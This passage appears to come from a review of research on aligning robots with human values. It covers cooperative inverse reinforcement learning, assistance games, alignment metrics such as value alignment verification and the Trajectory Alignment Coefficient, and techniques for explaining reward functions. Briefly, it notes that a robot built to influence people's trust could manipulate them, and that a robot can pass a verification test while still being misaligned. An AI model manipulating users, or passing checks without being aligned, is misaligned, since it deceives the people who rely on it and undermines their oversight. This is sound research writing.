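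Here b is the robot's belief before the person acts and b′ is its belief afterwards. Q is the total reward the team can expect, including reward from what the robot does after updating its belief. The definition is circular, since Q depends on b′ and b′ depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to find values of Q and b′ that are consistent with each other. The person in this model teaches the robot only to the extent that doing so raises the team's expected reward.

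The idea was tested in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen. In one scenario the person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. An IRL robot learns too little from this and never works out the right recipe. A pragmatic robot that sees the same wait reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup.

With four possible recipes, the chance of cooking the right one was:

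| Simulated person | IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Slightly noisy (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but the simulated people in the right-hand column behaved just as the robot assumed. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person can't or won't tell the robot which recipe they want. In most kitchens, saying "soup" would be easier than signaling it by waiting.

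Teaching by action also requires a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of someone who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Most people would match the colours, but the opposite code works equally well if both players use it, and the mathematics doesn't determine which code they will settle on.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how badly a robot can do if it never considers that the person might be teaching. In its example, a person and a robot start with a tower of two blocks and build one of two designs. The first design needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, and then the robot places the last.

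Suppose the robot gives the first design a probability of 0.25. A person who wants it has to place a block at the side. A person who wants the second design could start with either block, so an IRL robot assumes that they would choose the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, it raises the probability of the first design only to:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.40

The robot therefore completes the second design. Placing a block on top would only have made the robot more certain of the second design, so the person cannot get what they want. This happens whenever the first design starts with a probability below one third, no matter how rational the robot assumes the person is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*.

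A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second design would have put the block on top, because that would have removed all doubt. This would have taken no extra work, since the second design also includes the top block. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first design, and the more rational it assumes the person is, the closer it comes to certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal that takes no extra work, one round of this reasoning gives optimal play. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the numbers of actions, so a robot could do it while working.

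### When people aren't teaching

The pragmatic robot makes a new mistake if the person isn't trying to teach. Someone who wants the second design may place the side block first without a thought, and the robot will then build the first. Suppose that one person in four really does want the first design. The share of people who get what they want is:

| | IRL robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
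| The person just builds | 75% | 62.5% |
| The person builds so as to teach | 75% | 100% |

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that this ordering holds in any game where the players share a reward. A literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot, which looks for lessons in people's actions, paired with someone who isn't teaching. The proof has three steps. A pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teacher. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching. And a literal robot is the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with them.

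Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people in an online experiment. The participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants played an ordinary game and scored only for their own moves. In the other, they knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. The literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately in both conditions, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in the teaching condition.

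This is surprising, because the pragmatic robot used a leading cognitive model of teaching, tuned to these same data. The model predicted people better, but it didn't help the robot infer what they wanted. Part of the explanation is that people differ, and the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot was still right 90% of the time and beat the literal one, so real people must also depart from the model in other ways.

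Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to people whether or not its model of them is accurate, so people have more control over the result. They didn't test this with real people, but it is true in the block task for anyone who knows how the robot will interpret them. When users don't know this, Milli and Dragan's evidence favours the literal interpretation. Milli and Dragan suggest that researchers could help people give lessons instead of making robots better at spotting them.

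### Larger games

For a long time, CIRL games, which researchers now usually call *assistance games*, were too hard to solve for anything much bigger than ChefWorld. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant learns to predict the finished house and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to plan. It finds a good response to a fixed model of a person instead of solving for an ideal teacher and learner. Laidlaw and colleagues built that model by combining planning with recordings of five people at work.

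In a study with real players, each participant built the same house alone and with three different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the assistant an average of 3.1, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a system trained to imitate that expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

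This is good evidence that a robot can learn a complicated goal without reporting anything. However, the assistant could only move, place blocks and break blocks, so players found out that it had misunderstood them only after it had built something wrong, though in Minecraft each wrong block took only two clicks to fix.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with which a person and an assistant who start without a shared convention can provably learn to work together over many rounds. This is difficult because there are so many joint plans, already 10²⁰ with ten possible preferences and ten actions each. Using these algorithms, the pair eventually earns at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed plan would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher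 share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But the person has to follow an algorithm too, and change strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, which a robot carrying coffee could do only if the person told it how well it had done.

### What the person has to keep track of

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah object to what CIRL requires of the person. To teach the robot well, a person has to keep track of its beliefs as they change, and human cognitive limits may make this difficult or even intractable.

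In the cup example, the robot may be nearly certain after one push that the person cares about the laptop, or hardly surer than before, depending on the β it assumes. To know whether to push again, the person would need to know the robot's β and starting belief, and then apply Bayes' rule. The players in a CIRL game can do this because they both know P₀ and have seen the same events. An ideal CIRL player would therefore learn nothing new from a report of what the robot has inferred, but the report is useful to nearly everyone else because they can't do the calculation.

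People can't reliably tell what a robot has learned by watching it. *Here's What I've Learned* describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To find out, it shows the person several ways of carrying a plate, some of which put the plate in the wrong place. The person wrongly concludes that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go. Gombolay (2024), in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, cites research showing that people can get worse at teaching when they can only watch a robot's attempts.

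Explicit feedback makes the person's job simpler. In the office-supplies game, suppose the person makes two staples, as an expert would, and the robot reports that it thinks they strongly prefer staples. They reply that they have almost no preference, and the robot makes 50 of each. The total is 51.02, slightly more than the person could achieve by teaching through their actions, and they don't need to know how the robot draws its conclusions. In the block task, someone who wanted the first design could get it from an ordinary IRL robot by correcting its report before it placed the last block.

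This also fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion. If the report helps people choose better demonstrations, a robot can keep interpreting those demonstrations literally and still benefit. Milli and Dragan's theorem guarantees this only if people's teaching is at least as good as what they would have done anyway, and a confusing report could make their teaching worse.

### A new method or an interface

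TVA takes most of its methods from IRL. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 paper considers only linear reward functions, the same weighted sums of features that IRL has used since its early years. A TVA robot also has the same trouble as any other robot in telling indifference from distraction, guessing which options the person considered, and learning about features that aren't on its list. For her thesis, Sanneman lists as contributions a framework for working out what users need to know, measures of how well two reward functions match, and experiments on ways to explain reward functions, but no new way to infer what someone wants.

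TVA also does not need a new kind of game. CIRL allows the robot any set of actions, so a designer could let the robot display its belief, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already imagined a robot asking what a button does. Two-way systems also existed before the name TVA, including one that Yuan and colleagues published in 2022. On this evidence, TVA is better described as an interface added to existing inference methods than as a new inference method.

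But this interface can change what the robot learns, because people respond to what the robot shows them. They can object to a conclusion even if it fits every demonstration so far. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, uses this kind of feedback to check and improve learned reward functions. An interface also restricts the robot's design, because the robot has to represent the reward in a form it can explain.

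Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, criticise standard methods for sending information only from person to machine and for treating people's objectives as fixed. TVA also sends information back to the person, but it usually still treats their objectives as fixed. In the coadaptive proposal, a robot would do more than inform people. It would also estimate their trust and expectations and act to change them, for example by slowing down to regain someone's confidence. The researchers acknowledge that a robot able to influence people for the better could use the same means to manipulate them. TVA has the narrower and safer aim of showing people what the robot has inferred, although this can influence them too.

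The interface also creates a new inference problem, because the robot must interpret the person's response. Suppose the robot in the cup example reports, after one push, that the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, and the person says nothing. If people always accept a correct report and object to a wrong one 90% of the time, the silence raises the robot's belief that its report is correct from 0.77 to 0.97. If they are busy and object to a wrong report only 30% of the time, the belief rises to 0.83. The robot therefore needs to model how carefully people read its reports, as well as how they carry cups.

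## How to measure whether human and robot values match

A person's silence after a robot's report is only weak evidence that the robot has understood them, so researchers need other ways to check. Checking is easy in a simulation, because researchers write the simulated person's reward function and can compute how much reward the robot loses. They have no such function for a real person.

Even when both sets of weights are known, comparing them numerically could be misleading. Suppose the person's weights in the cup example are 1 for length and 3 for time above the laptop. A robot with weights of 2 and 6 would choose the same route as the person on every desk. Weights of 1 and 1.4 are numerically closer to the person's, but a robot with these weights would carry the cup over the laptop on the desk where the route around it has length 3.

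Engineers often check a reward function by training a robot on it and watching what the robot does. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out that this takes a lot of computing and can leave engineers with a reward function that suits only the algorithm and environment they tested. Other methods use the fact that only the person's reward function is hidden. Researchers can score any trip with the robot's reward function, so the person only has to answer questions or demonstrate a trip. The researchers then compare the person's answers or demonstration with what the robot's reward function implies.

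### Four assessments

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes four assessments of this kind:

| Assessment | What the person does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Says in their own words which features matter and how much | Overlap with the robot's features and their order |
| Feature selection | Picks the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and gives them weights | The same overlap |
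| Preference questions | Picks the best of several trips, again and again | Share of answers that match the robot's |
| Best demonstration | Shows the best trip they can | How good the trip is under the robot's reward function |

Sanneman and colleagues note that the same assessments can measure two things. If people answer according to what they want, the score shows how well the robot has learned their values. If they answer according to what they think the robot is trying to do, it shows how well they understand the robot. Transparent value alignment depends on both the robot's learning and people's understanding.

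The first two assessments use *intersection over union*, which is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number of different items in the two lists together:

score = |S_H ∩ S_R| / |S_H ∪ S_R|

S_H contains the features the person names and every comparison between them, such as "tilt matters more than time". S_R contains the same for the robot. Suppose the robot ranks tilt first, the laptop second and time third. S_R then has six items: three features and three comparisons. If the person says only that tilt matters more than time, S_H has two features and one comparison. All three are also in S_R, so the person scores 3/6, or 0.5.

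In later work, Sanneman and colleagues use a simpler version called *feature ranking*. The person ranks a fixed list of features, and the score depends only on the pairwise comparisons in that ranking. If the robot's order is A > B > C, its comparisons are A > B, A > C and B > C. A person who answers A > C > B agrees with the first two but has C > B instead of B > C. The two lists contain four distinct comparisons in total and share two of them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. This is lower than the two-thirds of comparisons the person got right because the formula counts both versions of the disputed one.

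For preference questions, the score is the share of correct answers:

score = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|

where q_H is the set of the person's answers and q_R is the set of answers that the robot's reward function gives. The proposal is to choose the questions that should reveal the most information.

The best demonstration score measures how far the person's trip falls short of the best one:

score = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

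Here ξ_H is the person's trip, ξ* is the best possible trip, ξ⁻ is the worst, and R is a trip's total reward under the robot's reward function. If the best trip scores 10, the person's trip scores 7 and the worst scores 0, the result is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

The 2021 version of this formula divided by R(ξ*) alone, which gives the same answer here but fails when rewards are negative. In the cup example with weights of 1 and 3, the best path has a reward of −2 and the path over the laptop has a reward of −4. The old formula would give the worse path a score of 2, above the score of 1 for a perfect demonstration. The new formula avoids this, but its scores depend on how bad the worst possible path is. If those two paths are the only options, the path over the laptop scores 0. If the arm could also hover over the laptop until its reward fell to −22, the same path would score 0.9.

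The proposal adds the four scores with equal weight because all are meant to run from 0 to 1. However, the same score can mean different things on different measures. Someone answering at random would average 0.4 when ranking three features and 0.5 when choosing between two trips, but could score almost anything on a demonstration.

### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested the four measures in an experiment with people and then ran a factor analysis, which explains scores that rise and fall together across participants by a smaller number of underlying factors. According to Sanneman, the analysis indicated two such factors. *Feature alignment* is how closely the person and the robot agree on which features matter and how much. *Policy alignment* is how closely the behaviours that follow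 from their reward functions match.

The 2021 proposal had already grouped the assessments this way, with free response and feature selection in one group and preference questions and demonstrations in the other. This makes the result more convincing than a pattern noticed only afterwards. Still, a factor analysis of only four measures can hardly find more than two factors, so a larger set might reveal others. The analysis also shows only which scores go together, not whether a robot with high scores will do what the person wants in a new room.

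The two kinds of alignment can come apart completely. Take the mug delivery in which the direct route has 10 steps, 4 of them near the laptop, and the detour avoids the laptop. The person's weights are 1 for time and 3 for the laptop (both count as costs), so they demonstrate the detour. Here are two robots on two desks:

| Length of detour | Robot's weights for time and laptop | Robot's cost for direct route and detour | Feature ranking score | Best demonstration score |
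|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 1 and 1.2 | 14.8 and 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 steps | 2 and 1 | 24 and 22 | 0 | 1 |

The first robot ranks the laptop above time, as the person does, but by too little to justify the detour, so it takes the direct route. The second ranks time above the laptop but still takes the detour, because it is only one step longer there. At the first desk, the second robot would go straight past the laptop, so a good policy score at one desk is weak evidence of how a robot will behave at other desks.

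In an experiment by Sanneman and colleagues with coloured samples, people's feature ranking scores fell as the robot's explanations became less accurate, but their demonstration scores were not significantly related to the accuracy of the explanations.

Feature rankings have the added weakness of depending on units. If engineers measure a distance in millimetres instead of centimetres, a weight one-tenth the size produces the same behaviour, so the feature may drop in the ranking even though the robot acts exactly as before.

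### A driving test for values

Sometimes a person only needs to know whether a robot is good enough to use. Brown and colleagues call this problem *value alignment verification* and compare the solution to a driving test, a short set of questions that works for any robot. They count a robot as aligned to within ε if

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s

where V* is the total reward the person could expect from the best policy and V^π′ is what they could expect from the robot's policy. Both use the person's reward function. Exact alignment means that ε is zero.

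The test works because a linear reward function turns every preference into a constraint on the weights. Suppose the person prefers trip A to trip B, and that Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the trips' feature totals. A robot with weights w′ agrees only if

w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

Each question divides the possible sets of weights into two groups, and the robot's answer shows which group its own weights belong to. The tester never has to see them. In the cup example, where the short path has length 1 and exposure 1, a person with weights of 1 and 3 could ask about three desks:

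| Length of the way round | Right answer | What the answer shows about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Go round | The laptop has more weight than length |
| 3 | Go round | The laptop has more than twice the weight of length |
| 5 | Go over | The laptop has less than four times the weight of length |

A robot that gets the last two questions right must also get the first one right, so the tester can leave it out. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove such redundant questions. In one of their grid worlds, a robot has to reach a green square. It gains 50 points for doing so, and loses 1 point for each white square and 50 for each blue square it crosses. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that acts rationally on a weighted sum of these features. One tests whether it prefers finishing to wandering over white squares, and the other tests whether it prefers crossing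 white squares to crossing blue ones.

The inequality has to be strict. A robot whose weights are all zero rates every route equally, so it could take the right one during the test and a different one the next day.

Testing is even easier if the robot can report its weights, as a TVA robot might, because the tester can check all the constraints after one question. If it can report only the reward for individual states, the tester needs at most one state per feature to work out the weights. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, no finite test can prove exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random might choose correctly every time. Brown and colleagues therefore tried several shortcuts. Testing the robot in states where a wrong action would be especially bad involved many redundant questions. Another shortcut, based on informative demonstrations, was nearly always accurate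 and needed fewer questions.

### Two environments in theory

Passing the three questions about the cup is only weak evidence that a robot would choose as the person would on other desks. A robot with weights of 1 and 2.1 would pass, but on a desk where the way round has length 3.5, it would carry the cup over the laptop, while the person would go round. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can be enough to verify alignment, to within ε, in every environment with the same states and the same reward function.

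The proof uses gambles, with the person's rewards rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Suppose some other state is worth 0.6. In the first environment, the robot can stay in that state or accept a gamble that leads to the best state with a probability slightly below 0.6 and otherwise to the worst. It should stay. In the second environment, the probability is slightly above 0.6, so it should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state at close to 0.6. The tester sets up such a gamble in every state except the best and the worst, and can then check whether all the robot's values are close enough from just two policies, one for each environment.

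The gap between each state's value and the probability is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the gap is 0.0005, so the robot has to agree with the person very precisely. Learning an unknown reward function this way takes more environments as the number of states or the required precision grows, but verification takes only two because the tester already knows the right answers.

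This result shows what is possible in principle. The robot must answer each of the two questions with its entire policy, so with 10,000 states the tester would have to check almost 20,000 choices. The tester would also have to know their own reward function exactly and build a world where a robot can jump from any state to the best or the worst one.

### Verification with less certain testers

Most people can compare two trips but can't write down their reward function. For these people, Brown and colleagues propose building the test from preferences. The person compares many pairs of trips, and an algorithm estimates their reward function from the answers. The algorithm then removes questions that are repeated or redundant, and those where the two trips are almost equally good. The remaining questions become the test.

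The researchers tried this in a driving simulator. With simulated people, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and collecting more than 50 preferences helped little. One of these tests used only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. In a pilot study with real preferences, the best accuracy was 72%.

The pilot is weak evidence that the method works with people. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves, and about half of the reward functions were meant to be aligned, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The researchers decided which ones really were aligned by judging whether one optimal trip for each seemed reasonable. They acknowledge that this procedure is unjustified, because a reward function can produce a sensible trip and still be wrong about situations that a sensible driver rarely gets into.

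Tests built from people's preferences can also be too strict. A test may ask the robot to compare two bad trips that a person has already ranked, such as one that spills the coffee on the laptop and one that spills it on the floor. A robot that ranks them differently fails the question, even if it would never spill anything.

The largest assumption in these tests is that the person and the robot share the same features. If the robot has an extra feature, it can pass and still be misaligned. For example, a robot might learn to avoid the left side of the desk instead of the laptop. The tester has no reason to try the laptop on the right, because "left" isn't on their list of features. The proof of alignment then no longer holds, and the tester can't tell from the robot's answers.

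Brown and colleagues reply that robots can learn to detect when their features don't explain what a person does, and can then ask for new features. They also suggest that a test based on approximately correct features could still be useful. Such a test seems likely to be useful for catching badly misaligned robots, but passing it would be evidence of alignment rather than proof.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

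A pass-or-fail test isn't much help to an engineer who is still adjusting a reward function and wants to know whether the latest change was an improvement. Muslimani and colleagues' *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures the degree of agreement. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one trip with the cup. A person ranks several trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by total reward, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

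σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ranks as equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. The reward function gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The human ranking and the reward function's ranking disagree on this pair and agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

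The coefficient counts all pairs equally, so engineers would need to look at the pairs themselves to tell whether a disagreement is trivial or deadly. The reward function in this example scores 0.67, which seems fairly good, even though it would choose a one-in-ten chance of a crash over staying at home.

The person doesn't need to know anything about features or weights to use the coefficient. It gives the same score to reward functions that differ only in scale. Potential shaping doesn't affect it, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations. The trajectories have to be varied enough to reveal disagreements, though, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour. In their test task, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

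For that task, they asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions. The reward functions were for a simulated creature that has to find food and water, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each participant worked under three conditions:

| Information about each reward function | Better one chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
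| The function only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| The function and its coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| The function, its coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the savings in time weren't. The times also exclude the work of ranking the trajectories. Most participants liked the version with the plot best, because it showed them which trajectories the reward function had ranked differently.

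However, the researchers generated the ranking of trajectories from the task's own measure of success, the time the creature spent without hunger, rather than from a human expert's judgment. They used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that engineers can make good use of an accurate ranking, but not how accurate a real person's ranking would be.

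A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements and a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips from the game Lunar Lander. Eleven other practitioners tried to match the researcher's preferences by adjusting the eight weights of a reward function. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the total reward for each clip. Spacecraft trained on the first group's reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. The first group also reported a 30% lower workload. Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the true size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was still slow, as participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

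Researchers also use the coefficient to compare learning algorithms in simulations, where they know the true reward function. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) found that the algorithm PEBBLE scored 0.88 on a running task but only 0.35 on a standing task, so a good score on one task may not carry over to another. *Reward model evaluation via automatically ranked policy alignment* (2026) proposes a similar coefficient that uses automatically generated rankings, so people don't have to rank anything. However, it is probably less suitable for finding out what one particular person wants.

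To avoid adjusting weights by hand, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward functions to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient:

average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function keeps each pair's contribution between −1 and 1, and α sets how quickly it approaches those limits. One mistaken answer therefore can't dominate the result, whereas the standard training method penalises a disagreement more heavily as the difference in rewards grows.

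A reward function trained this way should score well on the comparisons it learned from, so its coefficient on those comparisons is no longer an independent check. Muslimani and colleagues instead tested how well spacecraft trained on the learned reward functions could land. These spacecraft reached the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard training method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Spacecraft trained on the game's own reward function reached it every time.

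## How a robot explains what it has learned

Researchers can use measures of alignment to compare ways of explaining a robot's reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* divides these explanations into two kinds. Feature explanations list the features that count and how much each one counts. Behaviour explanations show actions that follow from the reward function, and the person has to work out the features.

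Suppose a robot that carries mugs has learned to lose these points at every step:

| Feature | Points lost per step |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 |
| Mug tilted | 6 |
| Near the phone | 4 |
| Near the laptop | 3 |
| Near the notebook | 2 |
| Near a person | 2 |

The two routes to the desk are the same as before: a direct one with 10 steps, 4 of them near the laptop, and a detour with 16 steps that stays clear of everything. Six common techniques would tell the person quite different things about this robot:

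| Family | Technique | What the person would see |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Full reward function | All six features and their weights |
| Features | Subset | Only the two largest weights, for tilting the mug and for the phone |
| Features | Abstraction | One weight of about 3 for "things that coffee would ruin", in place of three separate weights |
| Behaviour | Best and worst trajectories | The detour, and a long trip over the phone with the mug tilted |
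| Behaviour | Policy summary | Clips of the moments when a wrong move would cost most |
| Behaviour | Decomposed reward | The direct route loses 10 points for time and 12 for the laptop, while the detour loses 16 for time |

### Where feature explanations fail

Showing the full reward function leaves nothing out, but the person then has to work out which way the robot will go by calculating that the direct route loses 22 points and the detour 16. This is easy with two routes and one laptop, but few people could do it for an arm that can move in any direction past a dozen objects. The weights are also useless to someone who can't tell what the features mean.

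A subset of the features is easier to take in, but someone who hears only about the tilt and the phone may conclude that the robot ignores the laptop. They also can't predict that the robot will go past the laptop when the detour gets too long, because the subset leaves out time. The robot could instead show the features that matter at this desk, but then the person would learn nothing about the phone.

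An abstraction covers every feature but hides the differences within a group. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for each step near the notebook and 4 for each step near the phone, but a person knows only that it loses about 3 points per step near fragile things. Two routes are equally long, and one has 4 steps near the notebook while the other has 3 near the phone. The person will expect the robot to pass the phone, losing 9 points instead of 12. The robot will pass the notebook, because it loses 8 points there and would lose 12 by the phone. Whether this matters depends on how much the person cares about the notebook.

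### Where behaviour explanations fail

A single trip usually fits many reward functions. This detour fits any laptop weight above 1.5, so it shows that the robot avoids the laptop but not how strongly. The worst trajectory combines two mistakes, tilting the mug and hovering over the phone, without showing which is worse.

Carefully chosen trips can narrow the possibilities. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. A person who expected it to go straight through can infer that the robot penalizes mud. The robot can then demonstrate a case where it goes through the mud, which shows that the penalty has a limit. Our mug robot could do the same at a desk where the detour takes 24 steps and it goes past the laptop instead. Someone who has seen both trips can work out that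 the laptop's weight is between 1.5 and 3.5. The paper also cites research suggesting that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers, so a robot can use both families.

Adapting the demonstrations to the person also helps. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) kept a running estimate of what each learner believed, tested them along the way and chose further demonstrations based on that estimate. Learners' regret on test questions was 43% lower than with a baseline method.

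There may be a limit to what people can learn this way. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, notes that people in earlier studies still struggled with complicated policies after several kinds of help. Narayan taught 39 people online about two simulated robots. Some only predicted the robot's next trips, some also explained their predictions, and some had to correct a wrong trip as well. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in workload or in how much the 30 people who came back a day later remembered. Everyone found it harder to learn about the robot whose costs were more finely balanced.

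Of the 25 people who had to give written explanations in Narayan's study, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs, and they predicted the robots' behavior better than most of the others. In effect, they were doing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on the robots. This supports the common practice of choosing demonstrations for a learner who reasons like an IRL algorithm.

A policy summary saves the person from watching hours of ordinary behaviour. One common method ranks states by how much the choice of action matters there:

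importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Where the two routes split, the values are −16 and −22, so the importance is 6. On an open stretch where a wrong move adds only two steps, the importance is 2, and the summary would leave that stretch out.

However, the robot ranks the states by its own reward function, which may be wrong. Suppose it had learned a laptop weight of 1.4 from a person who actually gives the laptop a weight of 3. It would take the direct route, losing 15.6 points instead of 16. Because the difference is only 0.4, the summary would probably omit the one decision the person would want to correct.

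A decomposed reward explains such a decision well. The person can see that the robot accepts 6 extra penalty points for time to avoid 12 for the laptop, and can object to either number. But this method explains only one decision at a time, so someone has to choose which decisions to show. It also requires a reward function with parts that people can recognise.

### Explaining only what someone has missed

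A robot can also keep an explanation short by leaving out what the person already knows. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) describes RARE, a method for a robot that knows the correct reward function and works with someone who may not. RARE assumes that a person who acts badly has missed part of the reward function. It computes how someone would act under each possible partial understanding and finds the understanding that best fits what the person has done. It then finds the single missing piece that would help them most, and explains it if the benefit is worth the interruption.

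Tabrez and colleagues tested this with 26 people who each worked on a Sudoku-like puzzle with coloured blocks alongside a real robot arm. When someone was about to place a block that would make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot either just warned them or also said which rule they would end up breaking. Eight of ten games failed with the bare warning and two of ten with the explanation. People who ignored the bare warnings said they had distrusted them because the moves looked fine. The groups were small and the researchers hadn't predicted this result, but the participants' comments make it more believable.

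A person may understand any subset of a reward function's n parts, so there are 2ⁿ possible understandings, or 1,024 for ten parts. RARE also can't detect a rule that the person has made up.

RARE would be harder to use in transparent value alignment, because the person acts on what they want, and their actions don't show what they think the robot has learned. The robot would have to ask the person to predict its next trip, and could then explain whatever they got wrong.

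### How the techniques compare

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah predicted that feature explanations would work best in simple settings and behaviour explanations in complex ones. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports their experiments comparing a broad range of techniques on reward functions with different numbers of features.

Giving people the reward function directly worked well regardless of how many features it had. Abstractions helped understanding more than the remaining techniques did. These results go against the prediction, at least where complexity means more features, because the two most successful techniques both describe features.

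More features meant higher workload and poorer understanding overall, and explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward function also came with higher workload. With complex reward functions, abstractions were associated with lower workload, and people rated them more favourably. Designers therefore have to choose how much detail to show. Someone checking a robot before it is deployed probably has time to study every weight, but someone who is also running a machine may be better off with a few groups of features.

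For her thesis, Sanneman also varied how many tasks people had to do while receiving an explanation and how many robots were on the team. Together, the experiments suggest the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions were again promising, but they had to suit the task, the situation and the user.

People rated the scenarios more favourably when they included more robots. Sanneman suggests that simple, separate plans for many robots may be easier to interpret than complicated plans for a few. That is plausible, but a favourable rating doesn't show that someone understood the plans.

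### The information bottleneck

If abstractions have to suit the situation, someone has to choose the groups, and doing this by hand for every robot would be slow. Sanneman and colleagues generate the groups automatically with the *information bottleneck* method, which looks for the explanation Z with the highest value of:

I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

X is the features, Y is the reward, and Z is the group the explanation assigns to each X. I(Y;Z) is how much information the group gives about the reward, and I(X;Z), the *complexity*, is how much detail about the features the group preserves. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The number β sets how heavily each bit of detail is penalized, so a higher β gives a simpler explanation.

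A small example is a grid with two rows and four columns, where each square gives a reward of either +1 or −1 point. The chance of +1 is 100% in the first column, 75% in the second, 25% in the third and 0% in the fourth, so the average rewards are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The robot explains these rewards with a map that gives each region one colour to show its average reward. X is the square, Y is the reward and Z is the colour.

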